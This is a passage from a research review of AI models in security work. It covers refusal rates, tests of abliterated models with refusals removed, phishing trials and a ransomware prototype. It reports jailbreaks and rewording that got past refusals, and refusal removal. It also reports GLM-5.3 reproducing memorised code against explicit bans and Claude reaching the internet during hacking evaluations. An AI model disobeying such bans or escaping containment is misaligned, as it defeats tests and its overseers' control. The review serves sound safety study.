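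Another possibility is that people mention their authorisation mainly when they are asking for something that sounds bad. To test this, the researchers had the prompts rewritten to remove the authorisation but keep the technical request, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is the best evidence that the wording itself matters, but it isn't conclusive. The paper describes rewriting prompts that the models had already refused. If the researchers resubmitted only those, the rate could not have risen, and some prompts might have succeeded on a second attempt without any rewriting.

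Judging from the published percentages, only about 6% of prompts mentioned authorisation, and the 50% figure is based on only about ten prompts.

A second study supports the same conclusion with a stronger design. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked Google's open-weight Gemma model to repair 59 known flaws in Java programs, keeping the code and task the same and changing only the wording of the prompt. Gemma produced 32 usable patches with neutral wording, 13 when the prompt said the work was part of an authorised security review, and eight when it used professional security vocabulary. An abliterated version of the same model produced 40 with neutral wording and averaged 40 across the other two. Both versions ran locally with no provider filter, so the drop seems to come from Gemma's trained refusals. However, the unusable answers included garbled ones as well as refusals,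 so the drop does not measure refusals alone.

The effect varies among newer models. Saebo and colleagues tested four introductions on five models, using 50 of their tasks: a university assignment, a company's own security team, a penetration test with written authorisation, and a benchmark. Three of the models barely changed. Opus 5.5 answered fewer of the 73 safe requests, between 27 and 37 instead of 39. GPT-5.6 Terra complied more with risky requests, and its correct refusals fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%, depending on the introduction.

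Stating authorisation can thus raise refusals, lower them or make no difference. The result for GPT-5.6 Terra should worry a provider more than the one for Opus 5.5, because an attacker can type the same introduction. There is also counter-evidence from full penetration tests. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found no lasting refusals in 400 runs with stated authorisation. It withdrew an earlier figure of 42% because service failures had been counted as refusals.

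Models may do better when the authorisation comes from the software around them rather than from the user. *SudoBench* (2026) gave ten models this kind of signal, such as a record of whether the requester had logged in and what they had permission to do. An AI judge then examined 500 correct refusals. In 71.8% of them, the model's explanation cited the authorisation information, while 10% had unrelated reasons and the rest were unclear. This suggests that models can act on a signal that a user cannot type. The sample contained only cases where refusing was right, so it doesn't show that models would stop refusing people who do have permission.

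### What a refusal costs

None of these studies measured how much time security teams lose to refusals, or whether refusals made any attack more damaging. Campbell and colleagues describe comparing each student team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result. They also point out that a person can rephrase a refused question, but an automated agent may fail and may even report the job as finished.

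How much a refusal disrupts the work depends on what the user can do next. Saebo and colleagues ended a test and recorded a refusal as soon as a filter sent the request to a fallback model, but a paying customer might have received a usable answer from that older model. Another team might switch to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did when its forensic work was blocked in July 2026. A team that has one ready may lose only minutes.

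Switching to an open-weight model may not mean accepting worse results. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78.1% of the safe requests it answered, but it refused many others. Counting refusals as failures, the three open-weight models completed between 62% and 68% of the safe requests, more than any closed model.

A model can also become less accurate without refusing, which refusal rates don't measure. In a separate test by Li and colleagues, Gemma gave usable answers about 97% of the time when asked to name the type of weakness in a piece of code. It was right in 23% of cases with neutral wording, but in about 17% when the prompt mentioned authorisation. The abliterated version was right in 18 to 19% of cases with either wording. An analyst would notice a refusal and look for help elsewhere, but might well act on a wrong answer.

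A particular team also can't use the published rates to predict how often it will be refused. A third of the requests in *CyberDualEval* are for exploits, far more than most defenders need, and the researchers ran each request only once. Neither *CyberDualEval* nor Campbell and colleagues compared ordinary accounts with verified ones, so refusal rates could be very different for a penetration tester in a verified-access programme.

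## What tests of models without safeguards have found

Refusal rates measure how often a model declines a request, but not how well it would have done the work. To find that out, researchers test models with some or all of their safeguards off. Developers and government institutes do this mostly to estimate the worst an attacker could achieve. Security researchers want to know whether an uncensored model does their work better than the standard version it came from.

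### How a refusal spoils a capability test

A test normally gives no marks for a refusal, so a model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that can't. In 2025, while preparing to release its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI found that the model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version altered to stop refusing and trained further in biology scored above the estimate for human experts, which was about 20%.

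Provider filters can also block tests of hosted models. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), compared the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with those of leading American models. They tested the closed American models with "system-level safeguards disabled", to reduce refusals and measure the most the models could do. *CyberDualEval* suggests that, with the filters on, the comparison might have measured little except the filters. The institutes mention disabling only system-level safeguards, so some trained refusals may have remained.

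### The safety gap

The research organisation FAR.AI uses the term "safety gap" for the difference between what a model's training makes it refuse and what it can do once the refusals are gone. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only* describes how its researchers measured this gap in five of Meta's Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They chose hazardous chemistry as the subject and took two measurements, with safeguards and without. Accuracy is how often a model picks the right answer to multiple-choice questions. Compliance is how far it answers dangerous requests, which the researchers wrote by turning some of the same questions into open-ended ones. They then multiplied the two:

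effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

A hypothetical example shows why model size matters. Suppose a small model answers 40% of the questions correctly and a large one answers 70%. Both comply with 10% of dangerous requests with safeguards on and 90% with them off. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives a score that rises from 0.04 to 0.36 for the small model and from 0.07 to 0.63 for the large one when safeguards are removed. The gap between the scores with and without safeguards is 0.32 for the small model and 0.56 for the large one, although their refusals were equally easy to remove.

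The real Llama models followed this pattern. Larger models knew more, removing safeguards made them much more compliant, and the gap widened with size. Therefore, if a developer makes a model more capable without making its refusals harder to remove, an attacker can get more out of it.

The formula is crude, however. On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing but answers every question would still score about 0.25 by guessing. Picking the right option is also much easier than giving instructions that work. FAR.AI's toolkit also measures the quality of a model's writing but leaves it out of the formula, so fluent and garbled answers can count equally. FAR.AI warns that its small datasets may not fully reveal what a model can do.

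The chemistry result doesn't necessarily apply to hacking. A safety gap can only be large if the standard model refuses the requests, and OpenAI's study found that the standard gpt-oss refused them in biology but not in cybersecurity.

### OpenAI's worst case for its own model

Wallace and colleagues objected to the usual practice of judging an open-weight model before release by how often it refuses unsafe prompts, because a determined attacker would change the model first. They therefore considered an attacker with specialist skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. They made a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing, trained it further in biology and hacking, and compared it with OpenAI's own closed model o3. They also compared its biology results with those of three rival open-weight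 models.

In biology the changes made a big difference, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. But it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by one point, and it was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

The changes made almost no difference to gpt-oss's hacking performance. The standard model had never refused any of the hacking tests, so removing its refusals could not help. Extra training raised its score on professional-level competition puzzles slightly, but by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The altered gpt-oss failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon.

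According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either field. OpenAI uses that label for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The company released the standard model and kept the altered versions private.

OpenAI was judging its own product, so it matters whether the likely errors favoured the company. The researchers did not alter the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which strengthens the finding that its release added little. The estimate of gpt-oss's absolute ability could be too low, because the researchers used fairly simple tools and small training sets. A worst-case test shows only the worst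 that the testers managed to produce, and a more skilled attacker might do better.

The hacking result is also out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking when it tested the model in 2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. A developer releasing a model now can't rely on OpenAI's reassuring finding about gpt-oss, but it could repeat the method.

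### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release because the model could build sophisticated exploits on its own. By September, the question was whether an open-weight model had caught up. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had similar strengths. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that it built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), against 56 (13.7%) for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance.

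Fasano and colleagues tested the safeguards separately. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking ability available to malicious actors, but added that defenders could benefit from it too.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that restricted, closed models are safer. But others also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. Fasano and colleagues cite an assessment from CAISI, published twelve days earlier, that ranked it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular ran the standard release through 13 multistage attack scenarios. The model refused none of them and completed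 three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

A safeguarded Claude model normally has provider filters around it, while a private copy of GLM-5.3 has only its trained refusals. The test is a fair guide to the safeguards an attacker faces with each product, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's training is harder to undo than Zhipu's. Showing that would require testing Claude with its filters off.

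Irregular also found a reason why tests can overstate a model's ability. In a separate exercise, it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on code memorised in training, which can reveal changes to the original. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular explicitly banned it from doing so. Closed models had also used memorised code, and cutting off internet access does not prevent this because the code is already in the weights. Even after removing refusals, which can make scores too low, testers need code that was not in the model's training data to avoid inflated scores.

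### Whether uncensored models do security work better

To choose a model, a security team needs to know whether an uncensored version solves more of the team's tasks than the standard one, which a worst-case test doesn't measure. In *Abliterated, but Better?*, Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026) tested this with two model families, DeepSeek and GLM. For each family, they gave the same tasks to the standard version and to an abliterated version that somebody else had published.

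The tasks came from two public benchmarks. CVE-Bench uses known flaws in real web applications. The researchers used 39 of these flaws, each once with a description and once without, for 78 tasks. In CyberGym, a model gets a program's source code and a description of a flaw, and has to produce a proof of concept that triggers it. The researchers selected 120 of its 1,507 tasks.

| Comparison | Tasks | Solved by standard version | Solved by abliterated version | Difference in percentage points |
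|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek on CVE-Bench | 78 | 17 | 14 | −3.85 |
| DeepSeek on CyberGym | 120 | 17 | 19 | +1.67 |
| GLM on CVE-Bench | 78 | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| GLM on CyberGym | 120 | 22 | 36 | +11.67 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The equal totals for GLM on CVE-Bench don't prove that the two versions are equally good. Each solved three tasks that the other did not, and the uncertainty is about six points in either direction.

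The significant result looks strong at first. Both GLM versions solved 16 of the CyberGym tasks, and both failed 78. These 94 tasks can't show which version is better. Of the remaining 26, the abliterated version alone solved 20 and the standard version alone solved six. The gain is therefore

20 − 6 = 14 tasks, and 14/120 = 11.67 percentage points

If the two versions were equally good, each of those 26 tasks would be as likely to go one way as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to six would happen about 0.94% of the time. But the researchers made four main comparisons, which made it more likely that at least one would look striking by chance. To correct for this, they multiplied this probability, the smallest of the four, by four. The result is 3.7%, below the customary 5% limit.

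The one favourable result only just passed the significance test. If the standard version had also solved one of those 20 tasks, the split would be 19 to six and the gain 13 tasks, or 10.83 points. The probability would rise to 1.46%, or 5.9% after the correction, and the result would no longer be significant. A second run could easily change one outcome, since each version attempted each task only once. The estimated gain would hardly change, so this is not a reason to dismiss it.

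Zabihi and Pelaseyed's second set of results is more damaging. It comes from runs in which commercial services hosted the standard and uncensored models. On the same 120 tasks, the standard GLM solved 69 and the uncensored one solved 56, a difference of 10.83 points in the opposite direction. Across all 1,507 tasks, the standard version led by 812 to 632. The choice of tasks therefore can't explain the reversal.

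Almost any of the other differences between the tests could explain the abliterated GLM's 14-task advantage over the standard version. The researchers could not confirm that the two models were the same release, and the software around the models, the limits on each attempt and the grading all differed. Standard GLM succeeded on 22 tasks in one setup and 69 in the other, a difference of 47. A team that wants better results might gain more from improving its setup than from replacing its model.

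### Whether refusals explain the differences

Zabihi and Pelaseyed also looked for signs that refusals had limited the standard models' performance. Across their main and secondary comparisons, they found 41 cases in which the standard version failed and the abliterated one succeeded. An AI model read excerpts from the failed attempts and found no refusals. In 18 of the 41, the standard model had reached its step limit. The excerpts left out a lot of text, so the reviewing model could have missed some refusals.

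Still, the absence of refusals is believable, because standard models from both families hardly ever refused in *CyberDualEval* either. So any difference in success probably comes from chance or side effects of the alteration. The publisher of an abliterated model may also have changed other things, so Zabihi and Pelaseyed don't claim to have measured the effect of abliteration itself.

Results also varied when researchers left the models' refusals unchanged. On 20 of the CyberGym tasks, standard DeepSeek solved six at one level of reasoning effort and none at a higher one. On CVE-Bench, its successes rose from 17 to 24 when the researchers told it that the work was authorised and took place in an isolated environment, although the increase could be due to chance. With the same statement, each GLM version's successes fell from 23 to 21.

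Results from other comparisons are also mixed. Zabihi and Pelaseyed summarise *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026), in which David and Gervais recorded 1,500 attempts by AI agents at security tasks and 800 at other tasks. Abliterated models did much better in some model families and worse in others, and some of the examples involved no refusals. The abliterated Gemma that Li and colleagues tested was better at repairing flaws, but not consistently better at naming them.

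The uncensored version's advantage in repairs was largest with the wording that made the standard version refuse. This fits the gpt-oss results, where removing refusals helped with biology tasks, which the model often refused, but not with hacking tasks, which it never refused. It therefore makes sense for a security team to try its own tasks on the standard open-weight model first. If the model doesn't refuse them, the published evidence gives little reason to expect an uncensored version to do better.

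### Refusals, capability and harm

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines a request, a capability test measures how often it succeeds when it tries, and real-world harm is what happens to victims. People often confuse the three, treating a model that refuses less as more capable, and a more capable model as one that has already done more harm.

Kimi K3 shows that a model can refuse less without being more capable. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks that UK AISI and CAISI set. Yet on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, it never produced an exploit that would let an attacker run any program they liked. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. Ranked by willingness alone, Kimi K3 would look more dangerous than the public versions of the American models, although it ranks well below them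 in ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also treats the two separately, rating that model's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6 and its safeguards and security as "mixed".

The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. But the simulation had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and was built with a route to the target. A real company's network may differ in all three respects, so the one-in-ten success rate does not predict how often real attacks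 would succeed.

The harm an ability can do also depends on where someone uses it. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine could fail that many times without being noticed, but on a live system the failures would probably alert the defenders. Tests can also cause harm if the containment fails, as Anthropic found when Claude reached the internet during some hacking evaluations.

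Evidence of harm has to come from incidents. Blanco reports that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October 2026, more than a month after Zhipu released its weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is only weak evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, because a month is a short time to plan, carry out and discover a serious intrusion, and investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker ran on a private computer.

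## Laboratory studies of AI-written phishing and malware

Most of the tests described so far attacked software, where a program can check whether the attack worked. Phishing tries to trick a person through a message, usually into clicking a link, giving away a password or sending money, so researchers have to test it on people. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person, using details about their life or work. This used to take time, and these trials mainly test whether AI can do it well and cheaply enough to make almost anyone worth targeting.

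### Early trials against human experts

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), by Fred Heiding and four colleagues, reports a trial with 112 participants in which OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote less effective phishing emails than people who followed a set of rules about how recipients judge messages. Between 30% and 44% of recipients clicked the link in the GPT-4 emails, compared with 69% to 79% for the human-written emails and 19% to 28% for generic phishing emails.

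A year later the gap seemed to have closed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around universities and randomly divided them into four groups, with these click rates:

- Adapted spam, as a control: 12%.
- One email by human experts, sent to the whole group: 54%.
- Emails that AI researched and wrote without help: 54%.
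- AI emails that the researchers could correct before sending: 56%.

For the AI emails, the team's software compiled a profile of each person from online searches, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it to write a message. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The researchers took about 34 minutes per person to do the same work by hand, while the automated version cost roughly four cents per email.

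The trial by Heiding and colleagues was too small to support their conclusion that the AI performed "on par with human experts". With about 25 people in a group, a click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 72%. The control's range is about 4% to 30%, so the trial does show that the AI emails beat the control. But the AI's true click rate could have been more than 25 percentage points above or below the experts'. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote a single email for everyone in their group while the AI tailored each email.

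Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) published the same click rates in a journal article, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*. Although the article is dated 2026, its results are evidence about the models of 2024.

### Older volunteers

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, and university students are a poor guide to how older people respond to phishing. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to send one to three AI-written emails to each of 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve people (11%, with an uncertainty range of about 6% to 18%) clicked a link in at least one email. Per email, the rate was 12 out of 268, or 4.5%.

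The trial had no human-written emails for comparison. It shows that AI-written emails can fool some older people, but not that they do so better than ordinary scams. The participants may also have been more careful than usual, since they knew they were in a study about email and received several messages within a few days.

Emails written by Meta's models drew eight of the 12 clicks. The researchers sent more of those emails (91) than of any other kind and used different templates, so the result doesn't show that Meta's models are the most persuasive.

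### A trial with 7,741 employees

In August 2026, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues published a much larger trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which tested the staff of TU Braunschweig, a German university. Given only an email address, their software searched the web for information about its owner. Open-weight models on the researchers' own machines then wrote a profile of the owner and an email tailored to it. A senior researcher personalised another 100 emails by hand using the same information, with seven minutes for each.

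| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives the first rate as 10.0%, which is the share of emails sent, not of those delivered.)

Czybik and colleagues probably overstate the effect of AI personalisation when they conclude that it almost triples the click rate. Most recipients of generic emails were employees about whom the search had found nothing, and they clicked on these emails less often than colleagues with some public information did. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, and their click rates averaged about 5.9%. Personalisation raised the click rate to about 1.8 times that level, which is still a real gain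 for about three cents per email.

The people with the most public information about them were the least likely to click on a personalised email, at 6.3% compared with more than 12% for everyone else. The AI's profiles of these people followed the wording of the source material less closely, which may partly explain the difference.

The emails personalised by hand did more than twice as well as the AI's. Only 99 arrived, so the uncertainty range is wide, about 17% to 34%, but it is entirely above the AI's range of roughly 9% to 11.5%. One researcher wrote all the hand-personalised emails, so the result may reflect that person's talent more than what human experts can usually do.

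Differences in design may explain why this result differs from that of the 2024 trial, in which AI matched the experts. The 2024 experts didn't tailor their email to individuals, and the AI was a leading hosted model with long, carefully tested instructions. In Braunschweig the human could tailor every email, and the researchers deliberately did little to get the best out of their open-weight models. Neither trial compared the strongest model available with an expert who had plenty of time for each target.

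Newer research from Brigham Young University found that AI-written spear phishing messages succeeded 28% of the time and human-written ones 21%, according to KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, a news report from September 2026. Participants correctly identified the source 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The article doesn't give the number of participants, so it is unclear whether the seven-point difference is more than chance. Samples in this field can be very small. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), a pilot study of personalised text messages, had 25 targets.

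### From a click to a fraud

A click in a trial leads to a harmless page. After a click in a real fraud, the victim would usually still have to enter a password, approve a payment or open a file, and at each step the victim, an employer or a bank might stop the fraud. One of the older volunteers who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction.

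Heiding and colleagues left these later steps to future work. This weakens their estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, because the profit depends on an assumed share of clicks that lead to money. But even a small share could be enough for a criminal. If 10% of recipients click and one click in 50 leads to a payment, one email in 500 makes money. At Braunschweig's three cents each, 500 emails cost $15.

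The trials can also bypass spam filtering. In Braunschweig, the university's spam filter was set to let the test emails through, so the click rates apply only to phishing that has already reached an inbox.

Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, reports on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks. For companies that send test emails to their own staff, the analysis supports measuring how many people give away their credentials and how many report the email, not just how many click. Reports matter because a single one can alert the security team in time to protect everyone else.

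The subject of an email can affect the click rate too. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews phishing experiments, including one on all 25,579 email users at a South African institution, where the most enticing lure was a pornographic scam. Comparing click rates from different trials therefore reveals little about the AI that wrote the emails.

Some researchers avoid deception by asking people to rate messages they know to be fake. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants read AI-written messages with varying amounts of workplace detail, judged how convincing they were and said how they would respond. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group gave AI-written emails an average realism score of 4.17, while another gave existing phishing emails 3.77. The more personalised an AI email seemed, the less suspicious people found it.

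Ratings like these help explain why an email works, but they are a poor substitute for measuring clicks, because people may not do what they say they will. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* includes an 11-week experiment with 138 university members in which researchers varied what they told participants about how susceptible they were to attack. The warnings didn't change participants' stated intentions, but did make them better at avoiding phishing.

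### Consent, deception and debriefing

People who expect a phishing email read their messages differently, so a realistic trial usually needs some deception. The deception conflicts with the informed consent that the Menlo principles normally require.

The participants in the 2024 trial agreed to provide some background information and receive "targeted marketing emails". Heiding and colleagues did not tell them that the emails would imitate phishing or that the team would record clicks. An ethics board reviewed the plan, partly to ensure the researchers used no more personal information than necessary. Afterwards, the team explained the deception to all participants and advised them on how to avoid phishing and reduce the information available about them online.

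The study of older volunteers also had an ethics board's approval, and they consented to a "behavioral study on emails". Those who clicked saw a page right away explaining that they had taken part in a study. The paper doesn't mention debriefing the 96 who received fake scams but never clicked.

The employees in Braunschweig did not volunteer for the trial, which Czybik and colleagues built into the university's regular phishing training. The university's administration and staff committee had approved that training. The researchers worked with data protection offices and analysed clicks only in aggregate. They also read every email before sending it and removed four. The administration and the staff council insisted on a briefing beforehand, so employees knew that test emails would arrive in the following weeks. A debriefing followed a week after the last email.

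The briefing probably lowered the click rates, which makes them harder to apply to employees who haven't been warned. That seems an acceptable trade-off, because people can't easily opt out of their employer's training.

The profiles raise another ethical problem. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge the objection that AI can combine public facts about people on a huge scale and draw sensitive conclusions that nobody could have drawn before. Someone who agrees to receive a few marketing emails may not expect to be profiled in this way.

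### Whether safeguards got in the way of phishing research

None of the three main trials relied on an uncensored model. In 2024, most models refused when the researchers openly asked for phishing emails, but simple rewording got around the refusals. The models never refused to research the targets. Heiding and colleagues point out that a good phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions, so stricter refusals would also block legitimate work.

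In a separate test of safeguards, Heiding and Lermen gave 40 requests to each of six models. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with one or more types of request. Many of the emails that the team sent to older people came from jailbreaks, but Meta's model wrote one of the scam emails without a jailbreak, even though the request stated the criminal purpose.

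The Braunschweig team ran its models privately, with no provider filter. It trained some of them further on invented examples so that their emails would be better structured and follow instructions more closely. The aim was not to remove refusals, although further training can weaken them as a side effect.

These results weaken the case for using an uncensored model to study phishing, since researchers can often get the emails they need without one. They also suggest that refusals do little to protect the public from AI-written phishing.

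### New York University's ransomware prototype

Malware research involves less deception than phishing research but more danger if the malware escapes. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built at New York University. Ransomware is malware that locks or steals files to extort money from their owner. In the prototype, a language model chose what to do and wrote the harmful code during the attack. The researchers wanted to know whether this was feasible and what traces it would leave for defenders.

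The researchers tested the prototype in an isolated environment set up to resemble a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. It used a smaller and a larger version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. The prototype stole files in 65% of the relevant runs, encrypted them in 85% and destroyed them in 95%. The smaller model identified 63% of the sensitive files the researchers had planted, and the larger one identified 69%.

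These are success rates for parts of an attack. The researchers had already put the program on the machine, and it did not try to spread to other machines or evade security software. Nobody intervened once it was running, but people had designed each stage and written all the instructions in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that a beginner could do the same. When the smaller model succeeded in encrypting files, it implemented the method correctly in only one of eight cases. Such errors can occasionally leave even the attacker unable to recover the files.

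Raz and colleagues state that they used only requests worded to look legitimate and no jailbreak, though this wording was arguably a mild jailbreak in the broad sense. They did not remove any refusals, and the larger model often refused to extract the contents of sensitive files. It completed that step in only 10% to 40% of runs, compared with 90% to 100% for the smaller model. The attack continued without that step, but the ransom note was less personal. A safeguard that stops one part of an attack may therefore do little to prevent the rest.

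The team chose open-weight models partly because it expected providers of hosted models to block the requests and suspend its account. Raz and colleagues cite a project that went further, in which Yamin and others combined censored and uncensored models to produce working ransomware samples.

### How the prototype became "PromptLock"

During final testing, the NYU team uploaded its program to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files with many antivirus products and shares samples with security companies. ESET (2025), a security company, found it there in August, named it PromptLock and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, ESET knew nothing about its origin except that the uploader was in the United States.

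ESET said that it had seen no attacks using PromptLock and that the program was probably a proof of concept or unfinished. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that it was initially believed to be criminal malware. The NYU researchers then contacted ESET, which announced on 3 September that their prototype closely resembled the PromptLock samples. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization* treats the prototype and PromptLock as the same program.

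ESET stood by its description of PromptLock as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, which is defensible if "case" does not mean "attack". The company also thought the function for destroying files was missing, although the paper reports that it worked in 95% of runs. The uploaded version may have been incomplete, or the analysts may have misjudged it without the paper.

If the file had carried a clear label with the university's name and a contact address, analysts might have settled the question with one email. Criminals could copy the label, so analysts would need to check it with the university, but that takes much less time than investigating an unknown program.

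The case also shows that isolating test machines is not enough to contain malware. Raz and colleagues write that they never deployed the program outside controlled test environments and released no usable samples. Nobody used it against a victim, but a copy still reached ESET, and others with access to VirusTotal's samples could presumably have obtained it too. Uploading a file to a scanning service that shares its samples releases the file outside the laboratory, even if the upload is part of testing.

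The team could have avoided the confusion by warning antivirus companies before the upload. Md Raz, the paper's lead author, told CyberScoop that none of the major antivirus products had detected the program. That was a good reason to warn the companies, which could then have prepared for similar malware without the public being alarmed.

Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" because it got people talking about defences. The publicity may well have helped, but he acknowledged that it spread so widely partly because of reports that the malware was "in the wild", or circulating outside a laboratory. False alarms like this make it harder to judge how much AI malware criminals use. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents and hazards, makes clear that nobody had deployed the prototype maliciously.

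### Whether models write malicious code that works

The NYU researchers ran the code their models wrote. Many larger studies check only whether a response contains something malicious, which is easier to measure but less informative. In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025), about half of all jailbreak attempts produced malicious content, but this included harmful suggestions as well as code. OpenAI's o1 had the highest refusal rate, at 77%. A response that counts as a success in such a test may still need a lot of skilled work before it can do any damage.

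*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews 13 sets of malicious coding requests. In one early test from 2024, 11 models refused only 28.7% of requests. Another, RedCode-Gen, contains requests for eight types of malware and uses VirusTotal to score the results. More capable models such as GPT-4 wrote more effective malware by this measure. However, VirusTotal shows whether antivirus products recognise the code, not whether it works. NYU's prototype worked, but no major product detected it, so it would presumably have scored badly.

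Refusals lower scores in these tests too. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an open-weight Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs (62%) of one hacking experiment. Even if it had succeeded in the other 47, its overall success rate would have been only 38%. The researchers therefore also report the success rate among runs without a refusal. The open-weight models in *CyberDualEval* hardly ever refused, but the Qwen result shows that a team can't assume an ordinary open-weight model will cooperate with every kind of security research.

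Removing refusals would allow a fuller test, but it could also damage the model. The design of *Willing but Unable* (2026) can separate these effects. The study tested coding models of three sizes, each with and without its refusals, on requests to write code with a particular security flaw. Across 1,260 attempts, the study recorded separately whether the model refused, whether it wrote valid code and whether the code contained the flaw.

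## How many uncensored models there are, and who uses them

Security researchers who want an uncensored model rarely need to make one, because thousands are already on Hugging Face. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608, and Lin and colleagues counted 11,598. The two larger counts include copies, so the three figures are closer than they look.

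### Models and copies

All three studies counted repositories, the pages where people post a model's files. One model can have many repositories because other users store its parameters less precisely to fit it in an ordinary computer's memory, then upload the result in several sizes and formats. 10a Labs counted these repackaged copies separately and found 8,164, or about 2.4 for each original. The number of copies per original varies a lot. Other users had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, more than nine each.

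Subtracting the copies brings the three studies much closer together.

| Study | Data collected up to | Model repositories | Repackaged copies | Remainder |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,182 | 8,164 | 4,018 |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | 8,647 | 2,951 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | about 4,600 | about 4,000 |

(The 10a Labs total includes 547 blends of uncensored models with other models. The copies in the last row are repositories with files in the main format for home computers, which probably include a few originals.)

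The agreement is partly luck, because the studies cover different periods. 10a Labs counted only models published since January 2024, while Lin and colleagues went back to 2022. Production also jumped in November 2025, after someone released a tool that automates the removal of refusals. According to 10a Labs, it rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338. At those rates, roughly 1,500 of the 3,471 originals 10a Labs counted appeared after the other two studies stopped collecting data.

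The remainders can still include the same model more than once, because two people can upload the same parameters. Hugging Face probably had a few thousand uncensored models by early 2026, and two or three times as many copies of them.

### How the studies identified uncensored models

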